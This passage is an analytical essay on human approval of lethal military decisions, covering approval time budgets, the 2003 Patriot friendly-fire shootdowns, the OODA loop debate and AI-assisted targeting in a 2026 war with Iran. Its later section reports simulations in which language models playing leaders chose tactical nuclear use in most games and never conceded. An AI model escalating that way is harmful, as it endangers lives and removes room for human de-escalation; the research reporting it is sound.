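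The objection is strongest against a treaty that only promises to keep humans involved. Partial limits can reduce what a side could gain by cheating. Suppose two rivals keep long-range drones away from their common border and cap the number of large ones. Either could still drop its human approvals overnight, but it would have fewer weapons within reach of the other's bases. If this cut the gain from being the only side to drop approvals from 3 to 1, the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt, and neither side would want to drop approvals as long as it trusted the other to keep them.

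Limits on slow, visible preparations also give warning of cheating. If a banned force takes 18 months to build, and a rival notices after six months and starts building its own, the cheating side is ahead for only six months. A secret software change gives no such warning, since the rival may not discover it until the first day of the war. The side that complies can also make its restraint conditional, with a right to withdraw quickly once it has evidence of a violation. That would shorten the time when only one side is restrained, though it would tempt a government to exaggerate weak evidence.

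A treaty among willing states would be easier to get than one that includes every major power. Governments negotiated the bans on landmines and cluster munitions outside the UN after consensus talks had disappointed them, and Løvold thinks supporters of rules on autonomous weapons will now have to do the same. The Council on Foreign Relations has similarly argued that middle powers should go ahead with voluntary rules on military AI regardless of how far the United States and China take part. A treaty among willing states could restrict exports of sensors and engines for banned weapons, and its members could refuse to host those weapons. It would do little about the rivalry between the United States, China and Russia, where the pressure to drop human approvals is greatest.

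It might also lose the members most exposed to that rivalry. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine abstained on the General Assembly's 2024 resolution, according to Human Rights Watch, though none had abstained the year before. They probably feared limits on weapons they might need against Russia. A treaty that exempted automated fire against incoming missiles and drones would restrict them less, while still covering the long-range forces their neighbors have most reason to fear.

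## Which military decisions leave no time for human approval

Any exemption for urgent defense, in a treaty or in a state's own rules, depends on knowing which decisions are urgent. Human approvers get only part of the time between detecting a target and the last moment it can be stopped. Machines need some of that time to track and identify the target, and the interceptor needs some to reach it.

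### Calculating the time budget

A ship's time to respond to a low-flying missile starts when the missile crosses the radar horizon, the distance beyond which the Earth's curve hides it from the ship's radar. That distance in kilometers is about 4.12 × (√a + √m), where a is the height of the antenna and m the height of the missile, both in meters. An antenna 20 meters high can detect a missile flying 5 meters above the sea at a distance of up to 27.6 kilometers. The missile covers that distance in 92 seconds at 300 meters per second, a little below the speed of sound, and in 32 seconds at 850 meters per second.

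Suppose the ship needs 10 seconds to track and identify the missile, must destroy it at least 2 kilometers away to avoid the debris, and fires an interceptor that averages 600 meters per second. That leaves 72 seconds for approval against the slower missile and 17 against the faster one. With the response times assumed earlier, at least three of five approvers would answer in time in 84 percent of cases against the slower missile but only 10 percent against the faster one. A single approver would answer in time in 70 percent of cases against the slower missile and 25 percent against the faster one.

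Captains also want time for a second shot in case the first one misses. If the crew needs five seconds to see whether the first interceptor hit, the time for approval against the slower missile falls to 60 seconds. Against the faster one, the ship would have to launch the first interceptor about three seconds before it had finished identifying the target, which leaves no time for even one person to approve the shot.

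Some of the shortage of time comes from a lack of sensors, so a state can gain time by adding them. A radar aircraft at 6,000 meters has a horizon of 328 kilometers against the same missile, which gives 18 minutes of warning at the slower speed and more than six at the faster. Its radar must be able to pick out a small object against the waves, and keeping such aircraft in the air around the clock is expensive.

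Better sensors can't give a vehicle's crew much more time to respond to close-range fire. A rocket-propelled grenade that averages 200 meters per second covers 100 meters in half a second, and people need about a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light they are expecting comes on. Some armored vehicles therefore carry active protection systems, which detect an incoming rocket and shoot at it. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) cites an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy launches it from at least 400 meters away. A reaction time of half a millisecond reduces that distance to about 10 meters. All 17 models that Boulanin and Verbruggen found were designed to detect, select and hit the target without human approval, which leaves the crew to decide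 only whether to switch the system on.

Short-range ballistic missiles fall in between. Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a student presentation at MIT, gives flight times of three to four minutes for one Iraqi missile and six to seven for another. He allows 20 seconds to detect the launch, 10 to 60 for the crew's checks, and 20 to choose a launcher and load the data. If the interceptor then flies for 20 seconds and must hit the missile 10 seconds before it would land, a three-minute flight leaves 110 seconds for checks and approval. If no satellite or distant radar gives warning, and the battery's own radar first picks up the missile 60 seconds before impact, only 10 seconds remain for both.

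The table compares these cases with slower decisions. The figures for the slower ones are rough, since they depend on distance and warning.

| Decision | Time budget | Time left for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a rocket aimed at a vehicle | Under a second | None |
| Stopping a low-flying missile aimed at a ship | 30 to 90 seconds | None to 70 seconds |
| Stopping a short-range ballistic missile | 1 to 7 minutes | 10 seconds to 5 minutes |
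| Hitting a mobile launcher before it drives away | 5 to 30 minutes | Several minutes |
| Intercepting an unidentified aircraft | 10 to 30 minutes | Several minutes |
| Launching nuclear weapons before incoming missiles land | 10 to 30 minutes | Several minutes |
| Carrying out a planned strike on a fixed target | Hours to weeks | Most of it |
| Invading another country | Weeks to months | Most of it |
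| Going to war by choice | Months | Most of it |

The decisions that leave the least time for human approval are whether to fire at weapons already in flight. An attacker chooses when to start, so its approvers can confer for weeks before a first strike without delaying it.

Some of the deadlines in the middle rows are less strict than they look. Fighters can take off while approvers are still deciding whether to let them shoot. A government has only minutes to decide on a nuclear launch if it insists on launching before the incoming missiles land. Attacking a mobile launcher is a harder case because the deadline is real and a large war would involve many such attacks.

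### When there are too many targets

An attack can also overwhelm approvers with many targets at once. Suppose 100 drones reach a base within 60 seconds and each needs 10 seconds of review. Reviewing them all would take 1,000 seconds of work, so the base would need 17 reviewers to finish within the minute. If three people had to approve each shot, it would need 50. These figures assume that software divides the work perfectly and that nobody hesitates.

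Early detection sharply reduces the number of reviewers needed. A drone flying at 100 meters comes over the horizon of a radar antenna 20 meters high when it is almost 60 kilometers away. At 200 kilometers an hour, it needs nearly 18 minutes to arrive. If the radar detected all 100 drones at the horizon, one person could review them in time, since that takes just under 17 minutes. Real radars often detect small drones much later, and hills and buildings hide them. With two minutes' warning, the base would need nine reviewers for single approval and 25 for triple approval.

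Sometimes defenders get no useful warning, and removing approval requirements does not help them stop a drone they haven't detected. According to MPR News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded U.S. defenses* (2026), an Army investigation found that the Iranian drone that killed six American soldiers at a command center in Kuwait early in the 2026 war had evaded the defenses.

The approvers could instead consent once to the whole engagement, such as shooting every drone in a group that is approaching from the north and doesn't identify itself as friendly. In the earlier model, this takes an average of 47 seconds if three of five approvers must agree and 137 seconds if all five must, whether the group contains one drone or 100.

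A mistaken group approval also applies to every object in the group. Suppose two of the 100 objects are friendly aircraft returning home. If reviewers checked each object separately and recognized nine in ten friendly aircraft, the defenses would fire on 0.2 of the two on average. With a single approval, nobody checks the two aircraft separately, so the defenses fire on both unless the software recognizes them.

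A mixed rule would avoid most of this by letting the approvers consent to the group but withhold approval for any object that the software could not classify with confidence. If the software flagged ten objects, two people could split them and finish within a minute, at ten seconds per object. The danger would then come from objects that the software confidently misidentified.

### Defenses that already fire automatically

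Boulanin and Verbruggen found automatic air defense systems in at least 89 countries, and the oldest model still in use dates from 1957. In their account of Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships, the rules are simple. The gun's computer checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its path leads to the ship, and whether its speed falls between preset limits. These tests don't identify whose object it is, and few guns of this kind have equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft.

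Britain's Rapier missile system takes six seconds from detection to launch. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air defense systems, reports that the Russian-made Tor-M1 can take as little as eight seconds from identification to launch. These figures measure how fast the systems can fire, and a particular threat may allow much more time.

Many of these systems let the crew choose how much to delegate. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that this American system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only when an operator authorizes the shot, and in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's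 designers could accept a high risk of error because it would fire only in a nuclear war and few friendly aircraft would be at that altitude, whereas Patriot fires at lower altitudes, where friendly and civilian aircraft fly.

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-step scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At the fifth step, the computer acts if the operator approves. At the sixth, it gives the operator a limited time to veto and then acts. With the response times assumed earlier, one operator answers within ten seconds only 15 percent of the time. If the limit is ten seconds in both cases, 85 percent of shots at real missiles come too late when the system needs consent, and 85 percent of mistaken shots go ahead when it needs only the absence of a veto.

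Adding people makes a timely veto more likely, but not timely consent. If any one of five people can stop a shot, there is a 57 percent chance that at least one of them answers within ten seconds. Giving several people the right to veto may therefore be the practical way to share control in the fastest combat, though any of them could also stop a shot that was needed.

Speed is a much weaker argument for automatic weapons aimed at people. Boulanin and Verbruggen found three models of robotic sentry gun, which Israel and South Korea developed to guard borders. Someone running at 5 meters per second takes 100 seconds to cover the 500 meters to a fence, and a loudspeaker can warn them on the way. Armed attackers could shoot from farther off, but a guard watching through the gun's camera would still usually have time to decide whether to fire.

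### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two (18 percent) were friendly fire, which destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 and killed three airmen. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes the review that the Army asked Hawley's laboratory to carry out afterwards.

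The Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22 when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. It seemed to be heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an electronic request for identification, got no answer, and fired.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without warning its crew. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered models used worldwide, but should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace and had not loaded one set of identification codes. DVIDS's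 *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that an American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the battery's crew had followed its rules of engagement.

The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about a minute, while Hawley says they had less than 10 seconds. They may be measuring from different points, but the gap matters because, in the earlier model, three of five approvers would answer within a minute 74 percent of the time and within ten seconds about 3 percent.

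The crew had time to wait, because the target was a Tornado on its way home and not an anti-radiation missile, which would have destroyed the battery if they had delayed. The ministry found that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed. The time available for a decision depends on the threat, so misidentifying a target can make it seem necessary to fire immediately.

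After the Tornado incident, commanders had crews leave the system in automatic mode but keep the launchers on standby, so that somebody would take a second look before anything could fire. On April 2 a battery reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, but because the system was still in automatic mode, it fired. The interceptor hit the F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

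The second look served as an additional approval, and it failed because the officer giving it did not know, or had forgotten, that it was one. An Army board thought the officer should also have aborted the interceptor in flight and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thought this was unfair because he doubted the crew ever knew they had engaged a plane.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a US Central Command summary that differs in one respect, stating that the command center ordered the launch. According to the summary, two batteries and the center all mistook the plane for a missile, and each one's report made the others more confident. If three crews each independently made that mistake once in 100 times, all three would make it together once in a million. But these crews influenced one another, and their agreement made the error more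 dangerous because it looked confirmed.

### Whether speed justified automatic fire

Automatic operation worked for its main purpose. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the secretary of defense, reported that Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Hawley, who had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, accepts that ballistic missile defense is too complex and too fast for people to run by hand. He also thinks near-autonomous operation is necessary when many missiles arrive at once.

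Iraq never mounted an attack like that. It fired nine missiles over 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The board concluded that a largely automatic procedure, with operators trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for these conditions. Patriot's two mistaken shots amounted to one for every 20,500 sorties, which would be an excellent error rate for most machines. They still made up 18 percent of its engagements because there were so few real targets. If Patriot had engaged 900 Iraqi missiles and made the same two mistakes, the share would have been 0.2 percent.

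The board put much of the blame on identification and communications. The encrypted system for recognizing friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. The board recommended fixing both problems and giving operators more control.

A computer has to calculate where the missile will be and when to launch, but an operator could still approve or reject the shot it had prepared. Crews faced only about one missile every three days, so they were not too busy to review each shot. The need for speed therefore justified automating the preparation of the shot, and it may also have justified automatic fire at ballistic missiles that a battery detected late. The case for automatic fire is much weaker for the Tornado, if the crew really had a minute.

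After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defense, unless its own controllers approved each engagement. Commanders also barred crews from leaving launchers in fully automatic modes, according to *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* on the military blog Trench Art. Hawley argues that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for outside approval and that the rule in effect put Patriot out of action. Patriot units did not fire again in that campaign, but no more missiles came either, so nobody learned what harm the rule would have done. The Air Force still held the authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

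The Army revised the software and tried a larger command post because it judged that two people in a van could no longer handle these decisions. The larger post resembles distributed approval, although its purpose was to help the people deciding understand the situation better. In a 2006 test, crews still often made mistakes like those of 2003. By 2017 trainees were learning to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley found that training was still too short and that operators moved on before they became proficient. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice.

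Human approval does not guarantee a better result. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard after its officers decided, under severe time pressure, to fire. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that the ship's combat system correctly showed the plane climbing, while the crew believed it was descending to attack.

The crew of the cruiser *Gettysburg* made a similar mistake in the Red Sea on December 22, 2024. During a Houthi attack, they fired at two F/A-18s returning to their carrier because they took the jets for cruise missiles. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed within one or two plane lengths of the other jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that investigators held the captain responsible and called the decision to shoot wrong on the information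 available to him. But his team was giving him bad information. The ship's identification system and data link were faulty, the operators on duty did not know that the identification system had failed, and the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. A radar aircraft overhead should have given the captain more time to decide, but its radar was also having problems.

*Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) also reports a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Two more approvers in the same room would have seen the same false information, but an approver on the carrier with a working identification system and a live link to the pilots might have stopped the shot.

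Misidentification is still a problem. On December 4, 2026, another American aircraft brought down a US Air Force F-16 in the Middle East, and the pilot ejected. The US military confirmed two days later that the cause was "incorrect targeting" (Phillips, *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*, 2026).

### Losing contact with the approvers

People often give speed as the reason for autonomy when the real problem is communications, though the two problems can occur together. On January 8, 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq, an Iranian Tor-M1 crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Bode and Watts report that the operator tried to get authorization but could not reach his superiors, because of either jamming or heavy network traffic. He had about ten seconds to interpret the data. Part of this account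 comes from the commander of the forces responsible, who had an interest in blaming the network.

Even with a working communications line, ten seconds would have been very little time to get an answer. The airliner was shot down because the operator could fire without one. A rule requiring him to hold fire would have saved it, but would also have left Tehran undefended against a real cruise missile whenever an enemy jammed the network.

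In Ukraine, lost communications explain much of the demand for autonomy in small drones. The pilot of an attack drone steers by a video signal, which jamming often cuts as the drone nears its target. The signal can also fail when the drone dives toward the ground and loses its line of sight to the pilot. Developers on both sides have responded with terminal guidance, in which the pilot marks a target on the screen and software steers the drone to it even if the link fails.

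A drone attack through jamming usually leaves time for human approval. A drone that flies 10 kilometers at 25 meters per second takes almost seven minutes. If the pilot already knows the target at launch, even five approvers who all had to agree could usually finish long before the drone reached the jamming. If the link then failed 500 meters from the target, the drone would fly alone for 20 seconds toward a target that people had chosen. They could not call it off if a civilian appeared during that time, just as artillery crews cannot recall a shell.

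Approvals are harder to keep when the pilot finds the target only at the end of the flight, or when the drone loses contact before anyone has found a target. Fiber-optic cables and relay drones can maintain the link, but they reduce range or add complexity. Another option is to make the drone abort its mission when it loses contact. Boulanin and Verbruggen mention a version of this in Israel's Trophy, an active protection system that, when mounted on an uncrewed vehicle, reportedly shuts down if the link to the operator fails.

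A military that wants a drone to keep searching for targets has to let software choose which one to attack. Human approvers can still limit the search, but they have to judge in advance whether civilians will be in the area.

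## Whether faster decisions win wars

The handicap argument depends partly on missiles that arrive within seconds and partly on the assumption that the side that decides faster usually wins. Soldiers often trace this assumption to John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became an influential military theorist. Boyd described combat as a repeating cycle, the OODA loop, in which each side observes, orients, decides and acts. For example, a pilot sees an enemy plane turn, works out what the turn means, chooses a maneuver and carries it out.

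Suppose one pilot needs four seconds for each cycle and the other needs six. By the time the slower pilot acts on what he first saw, the faster one has changed course, so the slower pilot's maneuver no longer suits the situation. After 12 seconds the faster pilot has moved three times and the slower one twice. Boyd thought the slower side would fall further behind with every cycle, until its actions had little to do with what was happening in the fight.

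### The evidence for speed

Boyd flew the F-86 Sabre in the Korean War and later asked why it had done so well against the Soviet-built MiG-15, which could climb faster and fly higher. He partly credited the Sabre's bubble canopy, which let its pilot see more, and its hydraulic controls, which let him switch maneuvers sooner. The US Air Force claimed about ten MiGs for every Sabre lost in combat. Later estimates of that ratio are much lower, and many American pilots had more experience than their opponents, so this record doesn't isolate the effect of acting faster.

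Machines have since done well in similar duels. In a 2020 simulation organized by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, an AI beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five rounds, though it had perfect information about both planes' positions. AI has also flown a real test jet against human pilots (White, 2026).

Speed matters more when weapons are deadlier. Suppose two ships take turns firing, and each shot has a probability p of destroying the other. The ship that fires first wins with probability 1/(2 − p). If p is 10 percent, firing first raises its chance of winning from 50 percent to only 53 percent. If p is 90 percent, its chance rises to 91 percent.

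Small advantages can also add up over a campaign. If p is 30 percent, the side that fires first has a 59 percent chance of winning each duel. Over 25 independent duels, it would win a majority about four times in five. This is a good reason to expect speed to matter beyond a single fight, although a slower enemy can refuse to duel.

Germany's invasion of France in 1940, which Boyd studied, is probably the best example of a fast campaign. German armored divisions crossed the Meuse River on May 13 and reached the English Channel a week later, while French commanders issued orders for a front that had already moved. France had more tanks than Germany, but it had sent its best mobile forces into Belgium, away from the main German attack, and kept few reserves behind the Meuse. Speed helped Germany win the campaign, but Germany lost the war five years later to enemies with far more people and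 factories.

### Why the cycle may not scale

Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, doubts that Boyd's OODA loop works beyond one-on-one fights. An army contains many people whose loops run at different speeds and depend on one another. Rushing can make bad information more harmful, and acting at the right moment may matter more than acting early.

Decisions also take up only a small part of a campaign's time. Suppose an army needs 72 hours between attacks to bring up fuel and ammunition, repair vehicles and plan, and six of those hours are spent on decisions. Machines that decided instantly would shorten the interval by 8 percent. Getting approval from all five members of a panel would lengthen it by about 0.05 percent, under the response times assumed earlier.

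Some of Boyd's defenders think the emphasis on speed misreads him. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, Johnson (2022) stresses the importance Boyd gave to orientation, the mixture of experience, culture and new information through which people interpret what they see. Boyd wrote that orientation "shapes the way we observe, the way we decide, the way we act". On this reading, a commander who misunderstands the enemy gains little by going through the cycle faster.

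Johnson also reports the complaint that the loop is too vague to test. The loop's defenders reply that Boyd meant it as an analogy. That is a fair defense of Boyd, but a government cannot use an analogy to estimate how much harm a two-minute delay would do.

### What decides battles

In his 2004 book *Military Power*, the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued instead that victory depends mostly on force employment, the way troops use what they have. Since about 1918, armies have survived modern firepower by dispersing, hiding, suppressing enemy fire while they move, and keeping reserves well behind the front.

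Biddle compared three offensives from 1918, 1944 and 1991 and analyzed statistics on twentieth-century wars. He also used a computer simulation to replay a 1991 tank battle in which American troops crushed an Iraqi force. When he removed the Iraqis' mistakes, such as poorly prepared positions, simulated American losses rose sharply even though the technology stayed the same. This suggests that a technological advantage helps most against an enemy who fights badly.

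In a 2023 essay, Biddle argued that the war in Ukraine fits the same pattern. Ukrainian troops broke through a thinly held front near Kharkiv in September 2022 but failed against deep, prepared defenses the following summer. Drones have become much more important since then. In early 2025, researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. Skeptics such as Amos Fox, cited in the Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?*, reply that drones cannot take or hold ground. Both claims can be true, because a weapon can cause most of the losses in a war without deciding the outcome.

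Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) tested whether larger drones favored attackers, helped the weaker side or ended close combat in three wars: the campaign for western Libya in 2019 and 2020, the Syrian civil war, and the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. They found that the drones did none of these things. In Libya, Turkey gave the government in Tripoli 12 armed drones in mid-2019, and the government's opponents destroyed nearly all of them within months. The balance shifted only after Turkey added air defenses, jamming equipment and skilled operators.

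Azerbaijan had more success with some of the same drones. It flew old light aircraft by remote control as bait, and Armenian crews gave away their positions when they turned on their radars. In the first phase of the war, Azerbaijan's drones destroyed about 60 air defense systems. Azerbaijan was also the stronger side, with more than three times Armenia's defense budget.

The most important battle of the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war was for the city of Shusha. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces soldiers marched there for five days through forests and over cliffs, then fought some 2,000 Armenian troops at close range while fog kept drones away. Armenia gave up soon after the city fell. A commander could have waited hours for approval of the operation without affecting the result.

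The study covers only three wars, and people flew the drones in them by remote control. It is good evidence that drones alone rarely win wars, but it did not compare fast decisions with slow ones. *The drone revolution?*, an academic article that builds on the study, objects that the debate leaves little room for views between those of enthusiasts and skeptics.

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist and former naval officer, studied military information systems in *Information Technology and Military Power* (2020). In the Battle of Britain in 1940, the Royal Air Force combined reports from radars and human observers in central control rooms, so its fighters could take off in time to meet German raids. This system suited the problem because the bombers kept coming and had to cross the coast. Lindsay also describes a special operations unit in western Iraq that got better and faster at finding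 and raiding suspected insurgents but paid too little attention to local politics. The unit's databases made this work seem more important than it was.

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) apply similar reasoning to AI, dividing a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* illustrates the difference between prediction and judgment with an AI that predicts rain and a person who decides whether staying dry is worth carrying an umbrella. As machines make prediction easier, good data and clear judgment become more valuable, and war often lacks both.

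This argument is theoretical and draws mainly on commercial uses of AI, so it does not measure how AI affects armies. It is also partly out of date, because newer models can weigh goals and propose strategies as well as make predictions. But they still need accurate data, which an enemy has a strong reason to corrupt.

### A thousand targets in a day

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, beginning a war that tested rapid targeting on a large scale. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that American forces used the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons.

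Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) report in *What is Human in Judgment?* that one Army corps used Maven to find targets 100 times faster, and that twenty people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the Iraq war. These figures measure how quickly a staff can produce targets, which is only one part of winning a war.

O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. They killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, on the first day. Nine months later, Khamenei's son had taken over, and Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's losses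 in the November midterm elections.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The United States won most engagements and did enormous damage in the air campaign, but by late November it had not won the war. To do that, it had to make Iran's leaders stop fighting or remove their ability to continue, and hitting more targets did neither.

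Speed may still have helped, although there is no way to test this. Khamenei might have escaped a slower attack, and Iran might have moved some of the weapons that the first strikes destroyed. The war does show that a state can have a huge advantage in targeting speed and still fail to get what it wants. It is weaker evidence about a war with China, which could hit American bases much harder in the opening hours.

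The first day is also weak evidence that approvals would have been too slow, because approvers could have reviewed the fixed targets before the war began, though not the targets analysts found after the fighting started.

### The school in Minab

Strikes on the first day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. In March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) said a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by late October.

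The school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. Air Force Times reports that it had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. American records still listed the site as military.

Journalists' sources disagree about how much AI contributed:

- Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes.
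- Sources who spoke to Semafor blamed people working with outdated information rather than AI (*Semafor's Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*).
- The Los Angeles Times found that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019, but that nobody saw the note because the military's systems were not connected, as The Decoder recounts.
- CNN's sources said the targeting software had carried repeated warnings to check old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*).

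The role of Anthropic's Claude is also unclear. The Decoder says Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest and does not directly create targets.

Most of these accounts are compatible. Software could have recommended the school as a target because its record was out of date, and a person could have approved the strike for the same reason. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a human made the final decision. If so, human approval did not prevent the strike, and two more approvers reading the same record would probably have approved it.

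An approver who had to compare the record with recent satellite images might have stopped the strike. If each comparison took 20 minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take about 333 hours, which 42 analysts could finish in one eight-hour shift. The building had stood in the same place for years, so waiting for the check would not have let the target escape.

The rush to strike was only part of the problem. An official told CNN that the failures behind the strike went back years, according to Egypt Independent. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reports that US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Verifying intelligence with AI is a sensible use of speed, because software that can examine thousands of targets can also check thousands of photographs for changes. The verification software would help most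 if it used different data from the software that chose the targets.

### People who receive advice from AI

At a congressional hearing in September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She was concerned that people may lack the time or information to challenge a machine's recommendation.

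Kahn and colleagues tested how easily such advice misleads people. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, decided whether pictures showed friendly or enemy aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds to look at the wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could change their answers. The researchers compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university and done the same task in a nine-country survey in 2022.

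Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, including those in which the advice was right, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 percent after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and skill at the task. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, but this information barely affected the public.

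The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure probably exaggerates their distrust. The count for cadets covers 516 trials, almost exactly the number expected if every easier round with AI advice were included. The figure therefore seems to include cases where people kept an answer that was already right.

The results are encouraging about training, but they do not prove that it made the difference. The cadets already knew more about AI, did better in practice rounds, and took the survey three years later than the public. They also answered questions for a small amount of course credit, without danger or fatigue. About half the advice was wrong, whereas a fielded system would usually be right, and Kahn and colleagues note that people make more errors of this kind with consistently accurate machines. The experiment therefore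 does not show how often an officer would catch one bad target among hundreds of good ones.

Several officers who rely on the same software may share its mistakes. A panel would offer more protection if its members formed a view before they saw the machine's recommendation, as the cadets did.

### Language models in simulated crises

Speed could also start or widen a war that neither side wants. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

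Each model used tactical, or battlefield, nuclear weapons in most of its games, from 64 percent for GPT-5.2 to 86 percent for Claude. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some concession, even when it was losing. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident. These replacements caused two of the three all-out nuclear attacks, and Gemini chose the third.

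GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The number of games was small, and the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. But the result fits a common worry that fast automated forces make the other side feel it must act before it is too late.

These games cannot predict how often real governments would use nuclear weapons. The models had only the information in their prompts, no lives were at stake, and Payne did not test people in the same games. In earlier work by Max Lamparth and colleagues, which Payne cites, language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Such experiments can reveal dangerous tendencies before a military relies on a model, although newer models may behave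 differently.

Human players can also escalate when machines speed up a crisis. Daniels cites a 2020 war game by RAND, an American research organization, in which fast machine decisions led to quicker escalation and the machines responded poorly to signals that the other side wanted to de-escalate. One war game is weak evidence, but both are plausible risks of removing human approval.

White, who works at the US Army War College, thinks the OODA loop is already shrinking to two steps, "predict" and "act". People set a confidence threshold in advance, and the machine acts when its confidence in a prediction exceeds that threshold. White accepts the need for speed but recommends a threshold close to certainty in an ambiguous crisis, a lower one in fast defensive combat, and a default to restraint when the machine is uncertain.

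White compares the danger to the stock market's "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and erased roughly a trillion dollars in value within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange automatically paused trading in one important contract for five seconds. Rival armies have no exchange that can pause them both, so any pause would have to come from rules each side had already built into its own forces.

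## Whether wartime restraints survive when rivals abandon them

A rule that a government builds into its forces in peacetime may not last in wartime, especially if a rival seems to have dropped a similar rule. When war began in 1939, Britain and Germany had both accepted limits on submarine attacks, bombing and poison gas, and both wanted them to hold. Within a year the limits on submarines and bombing had collapsed, but the limit on gas held between the two countries until the war ended.

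### Submarines

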